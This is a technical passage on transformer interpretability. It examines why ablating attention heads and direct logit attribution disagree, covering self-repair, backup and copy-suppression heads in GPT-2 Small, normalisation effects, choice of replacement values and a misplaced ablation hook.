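The form of ablation is a bigger problem. The paper calls it mean ablation, but the procedure replaces the head's query, the vector that determines where the head attends, instead of replacing the head's output with its average. The head then spreads its attention roughly evenly over the text and still produces an output. A head that already drew on material scattered across the text might contribute to the answer's logit much as it did before. If so, the ablation left most of the head's direct effect in place,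 and later components didn't have to compensate for it.

This would also help explain why the same procedure did so much damage when applied to heads that draw on the relevant passage. Replacing the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to zero. Those heads depend on attending to a particular place, and the procedure prevents this.

The paper has a more useful test of single heads on two of the models. The researchers removed or scrambled the relevant fact, inserted one head's activation from the intact run, and measured how far the correct answer recovered against its strongest rival. They compared the ten heads with the largest effects to the ten with the highest logit-contribution scores. The two lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. These models have hundreds of heads, so two random lists of ten would share well under one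 head on average. The methods therefore agree to some extent, but they disagree about most of the top heads.

That disagreement is about ranking and can't be converted into a gap in logits. The methods also differ slightly from ablation and DLA. Patching restores a signal to a damaged run, whereas ablation removes one from an intact run, and the contribution score, unlike DLA, subtracts what a head draws from the rest of the text. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer had high contribution scores but little effect when patched. The paper suggests that later components may change or cancel what these heads add, or that parallel routes may make any one of them dispensable, but its data don't support one explanation over the other.

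### Agreement in direction but not necessarily in size

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, describe a case where ablation and DLA may agree. They trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which each token places a digit in a cell. Some of its heads attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. According to DLA, these heads lower the logits of digits that the rules forbid because the row, column or box already contains them.

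If that is right, removing such a head should make illegal moves more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three of these heads at the point where the starting clues end. The logits of illegal moves in each head's own region rose by 0.94, 1.43 and 1.69 on average, while those in comparison regions fell by between 0.11 and 0.22. Ablation therefore supports the DLA result that these heads suppress illegal moves, mostly in their own regions.

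The paper plots DLA but doesn't compare it with the ablation figures, so it doesn't establish whether the sizes match. If the head with the 1.69 effect had a DLA of −2.5 relative to its average output, the model would have offset about a third of the loss, and the two measures would still agree in direction. Agreement in direction is a fairly easy test, since any head passes it unless the model makes up for all of that head's loss.

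The same paper gives an attribution figure for single neurons and an ablation figure for groups of them, so the difference between the two could be mistaken for a very large gap. The neurons are in the last MLP layer and respond when only one digit is possible for a cell. By attribution, one such neuron adds about 3 logits to the moves for that cell, while ablating the neurons for a cell lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4. Later components can't have deepened the loss, because only the final normalisation comes after this layer.

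The most likely explanation is that the two figures use different units. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated the 3 logits from the neuron's output weights, which gives its effect per unit of activation, and these neurons activate at well above one unit when they respond. An activation just under 4 units above the average would account for the whole difference.

Transformers that work on other kinds of data may not show much compensation. Tabular foundation models predict missing labels in a table from labelled example rows. In four such models, resample ablation of whole layers on 15 classification datasets produced little sign of repair. In three of the four, at most 2% of the combinations of layer and dataset had a clear direct effect that later layers made up for. Much more often (41% to 78% of combinations), the direct and total effects were both small, so the layer wasn't contributing much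 in the first place. These results are again for layers rather than heads, and the percentages depend on what counts as a small effect.

### What a survey can't tell us about the cause

Together, the surveys show that the gap exists in several families of language models, is often a large part of the direct effect, and varies widely. They provide much weaker evidence about why it occurs.

Ablation is an experiment, so we know that removing a layer caused the later changes. But the slope of each regression line in the Chinchilla survey comes from comparing different prompts, which differ in many other ways. When a model is confident of an answer, several components may push strongly towards it at once, and later components may respond strongly for reasons that have little to do with the size of any one layer's contribution. A slope of 0.7 across prompts therefore doesn't imply that halving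 a layer's output on a single prompt would halve the response. Testing that requires varying the output while keeping the prompt the same.

McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the same later heads compensate across different contexts, and what in the residual stream triggers this.

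## Tests of the ablation itself: replacement values, normalisation and code

Ablation itself can make a head's measured effect differ from its DLA, even in a model that doesn't compensate for lost heads. An unusual replacement value can disrupt later computation, the final normalisation rescales the logits whenever the residual stream changes length, and faulty code can ablate something other than the chosen head. One should check for these problems before looking for what triggers a response in later components.

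### What each replacement removes and leaves

Zero, mean and resample ablation each give later components a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth method, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant vector that changes the model's predictions least on average.

| Method | What later components receive from the head | How unusual this is |
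|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Heads almost never output zero, and the stream usually gets shorter |
| Mean | The head's average output | The head may never produce its own average |
| Resample | Information about a different text | Normal for the head, but at odds with the rest of the stream |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs predictions least | Nothing guarantees that the head ever produces it |

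Mean ablation can replace a head's output with a vector the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs some vector on half of all texts and the negative of that vector on the other half, its mean output is zero.

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablated model can have a combination of activations that no input would produce. The model was not trained on such states, so it may behave erratically in them, and some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting result of this. They say they first assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding that the final normalisation produced part of the effect.

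Li and Janson think this worry, as usually stated, is too broad. The value of most components can be predicted almost exactly from the values of the others, so changing any one of them nearly always creates an impossible combination. Even resample ablation does this, because it combines an output that is normal for the head with activations from a different text. Ruling out every off-distribution ablation would therefore leave hardly any. Some of these changes are also harmless, because later components respond to the new value just as they did to the old one.

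They suggest asking what kind of damage the replacement does. It can delete information about the text, which is what the experimenter wants to study, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on a single component to tell the inputs apart. If an ablation only deletes that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' probabilities, is then about 0.69. If the ablation instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

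### Optimal ablation

To find the optimal constant, Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss, averaged over the task's texts, stops falling. In principle, no replacement that is independent of the text can give a lower average loss. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so their loss can't be lower than the optimal constant's. Resample ablation picks vectors at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the minimum either. None of these replacements carries information about the text, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

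They compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, most of the loss under the three usual methods comes from the replacement values, and zero ablation is the worst of the three. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly reports that, when a model was reduced to the components needed for a task, more of them had to be kept under zero ablation to maintain good performance.

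These percentages describe a loss, and we can't convert them into a difference in logits. KL divergence is never negative, so a replacement that raises the correct name's logit counts as damage, as does one that lowers it.

Optimal ablation also has a drawback for studying self-repair, because it selects the replacement for having little effect on the output. If a constant happens to trigger a strong compensating response in later components, the search will tend to select it. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the model wasn't using before. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. But Gupta and colleagues found backup heads in Pythia models that contribute more after an ablation, which gives some reason to doubt that. A small effect under optimal ablation therefore shows that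 the model can work without the head's information about the text, but not whether it was already doing so before the ablation.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, shows how much the result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into a few active "features" out of thousands. One feature at layer 12 became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Zero-ablating head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head was driving it, but mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%.

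The result comes from one layer of one model, the effect sizes come from a single run, and the experimenter didn't try resample ablation. The experiment also measures a feature's activation, not a logit, so it doesn't measure a gap between ablation and DLA.

The 57% may be an artefact of zero ablation, or mean ablation may understate head 3's effect. The experimenter averaged the head's output over the same kind of artificial sequence used for the test, and all of those sequences contain a repetition. If the head signals a repetition in much the same way each time, that signal is part of the average, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. Averaging over ordinary text instead would help to decide between the two explanations.

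The replacement value doesn't always matter this much. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps continue ordered sequences, for example by promoting "Tuesday" after "Monday". They ablated it on ordinary text and calculated what share of the resulting increase in loss came from predicting tokens that continued such a sequence. With later components free to respond, the share was 27% under mean ablation and 30% under resample ablation. The total increase in loss could still differ between the two methods, but both lead to the same description of what the head does.

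### Normalisation measured in the last layer

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. To see what the final normalisation contributes, they looked at heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M (layer 11, counting from 0). Pythia runs each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond when one of these heads is ablated.

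They ablated head 2 in layer 11 (L11H2) across a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head had the highest direct effect. For each of these tokens they calculated $S/S'$, the ratio of the original scale to the scale after ablation. A ratio above one enlarges the existing logits. The ratio was above one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

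These percentages show how consistent the direction of the effect is, but not its size, since a ratio of 1.001 counts the same as a ratio of 1.05. Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by around 5%, which makes the ratio about 1.05. Suppose zero-ablating a head shortens the stream by this much, and the head has a DLA of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 12. The ablation removes 0.5 from the logit and the rescaling adds about 0.6, so the logit rises by about 0.1. An analyst who didn't know about the normalisation might conclude that the head had been suppressing the token, or that another component had more than compensated for its removal.

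Rushing and Nanda observed such rises with another last-layer head of the same model. Zero-ablating it sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head's direct effect had been positive. The head is labelled L11H10 in the paper's text but L11H0 in the figure captions, so it is worth trying both when repeating the experiment. Zero ablation is not always the most extreme method. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, it changed the scale more than the other two methods did, but for another head in that layer all three had similar effects.

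Zero ablation does the most damage in Li and Janson's comparison but raises the correct token's logit in Rushing and Nanda's, because the two papers measure different things in different parts of the model. Li and Janson's loss covers the whole set of probabilities, and most of the components they ablated have many layers after them that a strange input can disrupt. Rushing and Nanda tracked one logit, for heads followed only by a division. Zero ablation can therefore widen the gap between ablation and direct logit attribution in either direction, depending on where the head is and what is measured.

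The model normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, as well as at the end. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the normalisation in each later layer scales up what remains, and a later head's output may change for that reason alone. The exact accounting of the gap lists this change under later heads, although a change of scale caused it.

GPT-2 models without LayerNorm could be used to test how much changes of scale contribute to the gap between ablation and DLA, since such changes can't contribute at any layer in these models. Baroni and colleagues found that removing every LayerNorm step raised the models' loss only slightly. The fine-tuning wasn't what made DLA match the direct effect, because DLA still had an average error of 57.85% in a control copy of GPT-2 Small that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. An ablation survey on the models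 without LayerNorm would show how much of the gap remains, though the fine-tuned models may differ from the originals in other ways.

### The "around 30%" figure

Rushing and Nanda also estimated how much of a head's direct effect the final normalisation restores, using heads throughout several models. They divided the normalisation term by the head's direct effect on each token, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged over the head's top 2% of tokens. The average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

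The normalisation could produce this number by restoring 30% of the direct effect on every token, or by restoring all of it or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda mention the second possibility. They call the figure directional because the results without the cap and token selection were too extreme to interpret. The figure shows that the effect isn't negligible, but not how large it is.

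The paper sometimes describes the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and normalisation contributes 0.3 to a matched gap of 0.6, then normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. The calculation that Rushing and Nanda describe gives the share of the direct effect. Calculating the share of self-repair also requires the size of the gap.

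### A hook in the wrong place

Ablation code can also contain errors. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small that had its hook in the wrong place. A hook is code that intercepts and changes values while the model runs.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small produces 64 numbers at each position. The software joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, which gives the 768 numbers that the attention layer adds to the residual stream. If $z_h$ stands for the 64 numbers from head $h$ and $W_h$ for the rows of the matrix that multiply them, the layer's output (apart from a constant) is

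$$\sum_h z_h W_h$$

To zero-ablate head $h$, one sets $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty program instead set a block of 64 numbers to zero in the result of the multiplication. Each of the 768 numbers in that result is a sum over all 12 heads, so the program deleted a twelfth of the coordinates of every head's output and left eleven twelfths of the target head's output in place.

The mistake is easy to miss because the model still runs and each "head" still gives a different result. Huang applied both versions to all 144 heads on a copying task. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again didn't overlap.

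Huang doesn't compare ablation with DLA, but the faulty ablation could make the two disagree widely even in a model where no later component responds to the ablation. DLA uses the head's real output, while the faulty ablation measures something almost unrelated to that output.

### Held-out examples and matched control heads

A correct ablation can still mislead if the experimenter picks the heads with the largest effects and reports those same effects as the result, because some of them will be large partly by chance. Huang guarded against this by dividing 200 copying examples into two halves, choosing heads on one half and measuring their effects on the other. Each example consists of four random words followed by the first three again, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word because the model already got 99.5% of the examples right,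 so accuracy would not be very sensitive to smaller effects.

When Huang ablated the five chosen heads one at a time, the log-probability fell by 0.412 on average in the second half. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. However, four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation might do more damage because so much computation comes afterwards. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, excluding the chosen heads. The average effect was 0.051, still far below 0.412, so being in an early layer doesn't explain why the chosen heads matter more than others.

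It is much less clear that the heads matter for copying in particular. Huang also ablated them on simple addition problems, which GPT-2 Small never got right, and subtracted the effect there from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies that the same ablations lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. Huang then reran the test with 500 examples per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had one at least as large. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads affected copying more than addition by a clear margin.

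The GPT-2 heads have a real and repeatable effect, but part of it may be general disruption. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the effect could come from taking the model off-distribution. The addition task is also a rough control, because a change of 0.1 in log-probability doesn't mean the same thing when the model is nearly certain of the right answer as when it gives that answer almost no probability.

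Studies of self-repair could use the same design. An experimenter who picks the heads with the largest gaps should measure those gaps again on new text and compare them with those of other heads in the same layers.

### Separating an artefact from a response

One can find out how much of a gap comes from normalisation by repeating the ablation at the final position while holding different parts of the model at their values from the unmodified run:

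| Held fixed | What can change the logit |
|---|---|
| Later components and the final scale | Only the head's own direct effect |
| Later components | The direct effect and the final normalisation |
| The final scale | The direct effect and later components |
| Nothing | All of these |

Rushing and Nanda compared the first two arrangements and found that letting the scale change recovered a significant part of the lost logit. The third measures how much of the gap comes from later heads and MLP layers. Also freezing the scales inside those layers would show whether the layers are responding to the missing output or only to the smaller norm of the residual stream. The Chinchilla survey left the normalisation term out of its compensation figures, so the final scale is unlikely to explain the 70% restoration in that model's middle layers. The scales inside later layers might explain some of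 it.

Varying the replacement value tests for a different kind of artefact. If a gap appears under zero ablation but vanishes when the head's output is replaced with its mean over ordinary text, or with its output on any of several other texts, the gap is probably an artefact of using zero. The matched gap is the right quantity to compare across replacements, because each replacement has its own direct effect.

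Repeating the same ablation is also a useful test. Agarwal and colleagues found a head in Microsoft's Phi model that adds 2.89 to the written sign's lead according to DLA, more than any other head or MLP layer they examined. Ablating it reduced the lead by 0.46, but this effect disappeared when they ran the experiment again. DLA and ablation disagree about this head in both runs, but the first run alone would have suggested that about a sixth of the direct effect survives compensation, which the second run does not support.

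Huang's program tests the hook before each experiment. The tests check that the ablation sets all of the chosen head's numbers to zero before the output projection, that it leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. The first arrangement in the table provides a further check, because with everything downstream frozen, zero-ablating a head must lower the logit by exactly its DLA, apart from rounding error. A hook placed after the output projection would almost always fail this test.

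## Case studies of later heads that use, replace or suppress a head's output

If a gap between ablation and DLA remains after these checks, later components must be responding to the missing output. Researchers have traced such responses in most detail in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification because the model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary".

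The model is good at it. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do most of the work. Four groups of them matter most for the gap:

| Group | Heads | What they do at the last word, "to" |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
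| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Do more of the name-moving after an ablation of the name movers |

Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" has appeared twice, and the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the last word. The name movers then copy the name that appeared only once. Wang and colleagues use mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one.

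### Heads that act through later heads

Only a few heads in the last layers have a large direct effect on the logit difference. The four S-inhibition heads aren't among them, but they still matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four with their output on a sentence where "Mary" and "John" had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model then preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

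That experiment inserts false information, but removing information is damaging too. In a version of the model where only the circuit's heads worked normally, the logit difference was about 3.1 according to the paper's text, or 2.62 according to one of its tables. Ablating the four S-inhibition heads reduced it to 0.24. Ablating the three name movers reduced it only to 2.11, although their positive direct effects are the largest of any heads. DLA and ablation would therefore rank the two groups in opposite orders.

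The S-inhibition heads influence later heads by changing their attention weights. A later head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values. Because the S-inhibition heads write to the stream at the last word, they can change the name movers' queries and therefore which name those heads copy.

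Ordinary ablation can't confirm this, since it alters every route from a head to the logits at once. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. To test whether L8H10 acts through the name movers' queries, for example, one would:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with unrelated names, and save all the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original sentence again with L8H10's output taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the queries that the name movers would compute from this altered stream.
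3. Run the original sentence a last time with nothing frozen, but give the name movers the recorded queries.

The resulting change in the logit difference is L8H10's effect through those queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads along this route, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

The same procedure measures a head's direct effect if the altered stream goes straight to the logits instead of to the queries. The result isn't quite the change in DLA, because Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation, so their "direct" effects include anything a head does through later MLP layers.

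They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name to avoid and the position where that name first appeared. Reversing only the position lowered the logit difference to −0.99, whereas replacing only the name with a random one left it at 2.45, so position matters more.

Ablating the S-inhibition heads does much more damage than ablating the name movers they feed. The backup heads may depend on the same S-inhibition heads, so the ablation disables the replacements too. Alternatively, the name movers may keep copying names, only less selectively, and so fail in a way that doesn't activate the backup heads. The published knockouts don't distinguish between these explanations.

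### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once in the full model and expected the logit difference to collapse, but it fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. With only the circuit's heads working, ablating L9H6 after the other two name movers raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Path patching in the ablated model showed that the negative name movers lowered "Mary" less than before, and that L10H7 even began to favour "Mary" over "John". Other heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues identified eight heads that belonged to no other group and now had direct effects above 2%, and called them backup name movers.

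Four of the eight heads closely resemble name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 mostly attends to "John" and copies it, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

The backup name movers were chosen by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown. Two of them, L9H0 and L9H7, are in layer 9, the same layer as the earliest name movers. Heads in the same layer take the same input, so the ablation can't change these two heads' outputs. Any change in their measured effects must come from later MLP layers or the final normalisation.

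*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much the backup heads change. Zeroing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.58 to 2.36 and lengthened the backup heads' output vectors by 15% on average. Ablating a backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.047 in the intact model and by 0.104 when the name movers were already zeroed. Ablating matched random heads raised it slightly in both cases.

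The backup heads were already contributing a little before the ablation, which roughly doubled their importance. Their response increased steadily as the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. In the toy model of self-repair described earlier, by contrast, the second component contributes nothing until the first one fails.

Wang and colleagues suggest that backup heads might result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so could favour models with backup components. But Gupta and colleagues found backup heads in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) note in *Copy Suppression*. Dropout may have contributed in GPT-2 Small, but backup heads can evidently form without it.

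### Whether backups are a distinct kind of head

Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names on more general text with nothing ablated, although the name "backup" suggests that these heads exist to cover for others. They describe instances of this but give no rate, so it's unclear how common it is. They also report that researchers at first thought of name movers and backups as different kinds of component.

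They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers normally act on it first because they come earlier. But the intervention is drastic. It is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, so the backups may have been responding to something else that was missing.

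Fine-tuning experiments give some further support. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on the task for three more epochs. Afterwards, the backup head L10H10 attended and copied much as a name mover does, and its logit attribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The model's average logit difference also more than tripled, to 11.56, so part of the increase in L10H10's attribution reflects a general strengthening that included even the negative name movers. The result shows that a backup head can easily become a name mover, but it doesn't show that the head was one before fine-tuning.

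Ahmad and colleagues re-measured the circuit in 2026. They argue that the seven heads that fit their proposed rule already work against an upstream signal in the unmodified model.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

The negative name movers contribute to the gap in a different way. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly does one thing there, which they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it works like this:

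1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. That prediction is in the residual stream, so it shapes L10H7's query, and the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct continuation, "war".

The head's weights support the second and third steps. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query made from the token's unembedding vector matches that token's own key better than any other token's. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens that the head suppresses most.

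In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", while L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 much less to suppress, so it subtracts less. This offsets part of the drop in the logit, even though L10H7 doesn't promote "Mary". Some MLP neurons can offset a drop in much the same way.

To check that the negative heads depend on the name movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John" of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

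This may explain why L10H7 changed sign in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The head lowers whichever name it attends to, so if it attends slightly more to "John" after the ablation, its effect on the logit difference becomes positive. The remaining 0.08 was in favour of "Mary", which doesn't fit this explanation, but that figure comes from a different intervention.

Copy suppression can also make up for the loss of a suppressing head. Ablating L10H7 leaves the token it was suppressing more probable, and L11H10 in the next layer often suppresses that token more. L10H7 had a negative direct effect, so self-repair appears here as a negative gap.

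McDougall and colleagues combined the name movers' weights with those of later heads to see how copying a name would affect where the later heads attend. The negative heads attend more to a name that the name movers have copied, while the backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the name movers should therefore make the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit more.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backup heads' queries the part of the name movers' and L10H7's outputs that directly promotes "Mary", and most backup heads barely changed. Something else in those outputs must be affecting them, but the researchers couldn't identify it. The negative heads also depend only partly on the predicted name. In Pythia, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that removing the retrieval heads' entire output from the backup heads'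 input didn't increase the backup heads' contribution, so the GPT-2 Small result may not carry over to other models.

### What the 76.9% and the 39% measure

McDougall and colleagues conclude that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's behaviour and, by a different measure, 39% of self-repair in the name-moving task.

The 76.9% concerns how L10H7 affects predictions on ordinary text and has nothing to do with repair. The researchers stripped the head's output down to copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head had gathered from the 5% of source tokens that the model rated most likely to come next. From each of those contributions they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the source token itself. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, with the mean-ablated direct effect of L10H7 as the baseline:

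$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

The 76.9% figure is based on KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. A stripped-down version of the head that kept only 52% of every logit change would leave an error of 48% and, since 0.48² is about 0.23, would score about 77%. The figure is therefore not the share of the head's effect on each logit that the stripped-down version keeps, nor is it the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying. By other measures, the same procedure recovers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but 45% of the absolute change in loss.

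The procedure also keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether predicted tokens alone determine where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention scores from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered 25%, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting adjustments for each token. The main procedure's result needs to be compared with results for other heads, because versions of the same ablations recover more than half of the KL divergence for many heads that aren't known for copy suppression. L10H7 still scores highest among the heads in the last three layers.

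The 39% comes from ablating the name movers and recording how later heads' direct effects on the logit difference change. If $x_c$ is a component's direct effect before the ablation and $y_c$ its direct effect afterwards, that component's share of self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers the components after the name movers. The shares of L10H7 and L11H10 add up to 39%. If later components regained 1.0 logit in total, these two heads would account for 0.39 of it. The figure doesn't tell us how much of the original loss that 1.0 makes up for, and the formula has no term for the final normalisation.

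The 39% is also a share of a net total, so it would rise if some other head contributed less. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9, so reproducing the 39% may require trying both.

### Softmax redistribution

Compensation can also happen within a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when an experimenter removes one attention score and leaves the rest of the head alone. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the experimenter removes the first score, softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one again, so the second position gets all the weight and the output is still 1. Removing the first two scores together moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Each of the first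 two positions looks unimportant when tested alone, although each supplied half of the output.

Small changes have the same problem. Write $s_j$ for the weight on position $j$, $a_j$ for its score, $g_j$ for how much the logit would rise per unit of weight on that position, and $\bar{g}$ for the average of these over all positions, weighted by attention. The derivative that Edin and colleagues start from simplifies to

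$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(g_j - \bar{g})$$

A score therefore matters only to the extent that its position's contribution differs from the head's average over positions. If all positions with substantial weight hold similar information, their derivatives are close to zero.

Edin and colleagues looked for redistribution in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They chose cases where several positions contributed noticeably to the output and ablated the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both often had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined, as redistribution predicts. They estimated these effects within the attention layer, without rerunning the whole model, so that later components could not compensate. The experiment therefore shows that redistribution happens in real models, but it does not measure how much redistribution changes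 the final logit.

Redistribution of attention has only a limited effect when an experimenter ablates a whole head. The ablation replaces the head's weighted sum, so the head's own softmax cannot compensate. Redistribution can still matter in later heads whose queries or keys depend on the ablated head. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" twice before reaching "Mr" again, and an induction head attends to both copies of "Dursley". Ablating the previous-token head at only one copy lowers the induction head's attention score for that copy, but the induction head can shift its weight to the other copy and still predict "Dursley".

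In that case redistribution makes DLA and ablation agree. The previous-token head has no direct effect on the prediction, and its ablation effect is now close to zero too, so both methods would miss that the model was using the head's output. When the other positions hold different information, redistribution makes them disagree. For example, ablating the S-inhibition heads moves the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John", so the logit difference falls sharply.

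Edin and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give credit to both positions in their example. In their analogy, two soldiers in a firing squad each fire a shot that would have been fatal alone, and both are responsible even though removing either one would not have changed the outcome. They would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after the ablation. By that standard, a backup head deserves credit only for what it contributes in the unmodified run. DLA measures the direct part of that contribution.

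### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda propose a more general reason why later heads might take over. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and many components reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as moving a name. The first head to receive a signal that the job is needed does it and writes a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, a later head does the job instead. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model ordinarily works and would need no dedicated mechanism.

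The hypothesis fits the finding that backup heads attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it. It also predicts that some heads should have less effect when their own output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output back into its own input. For L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, adding three times the original output reduced the head's direct effect, and larger multiples reduced it further. They call such heads self-repressing.

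This is weaker evidence than it may seem. They also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grows under the same treatment, and heads with mixed behaviour. A self-repressing head might also be reacting to the size of the added vector. Because each attention layer normalises its input, adding a large vector shrinks everything else the head receives, including whatever normally makes it active. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would test whether the head is responding specifically to its own output.

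Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis, including the apparent lack of repair in induction and previous-token heads. The S-inhibition heads don't fit well either, because they belong to a chain of specialised steps that other layers can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model always has dedicated heads for them, while others may be too complex or resource-intensive for several heads to share. Either could be true, but without an independent way to tell which tasks are shared, the hypothesis can't predict which heads will show repair before anyone ablates them.

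## Evidence that later components erase a head's output

Ablation and DLA can disagree about a head when a later component erases part of its output, even if no other head compensates for the ablation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a token's logit and a later MLP layer erases 0.3 of it. The head's DLA is 0.5, but zero-ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because the MLP layer no longer subtracts 0.3.

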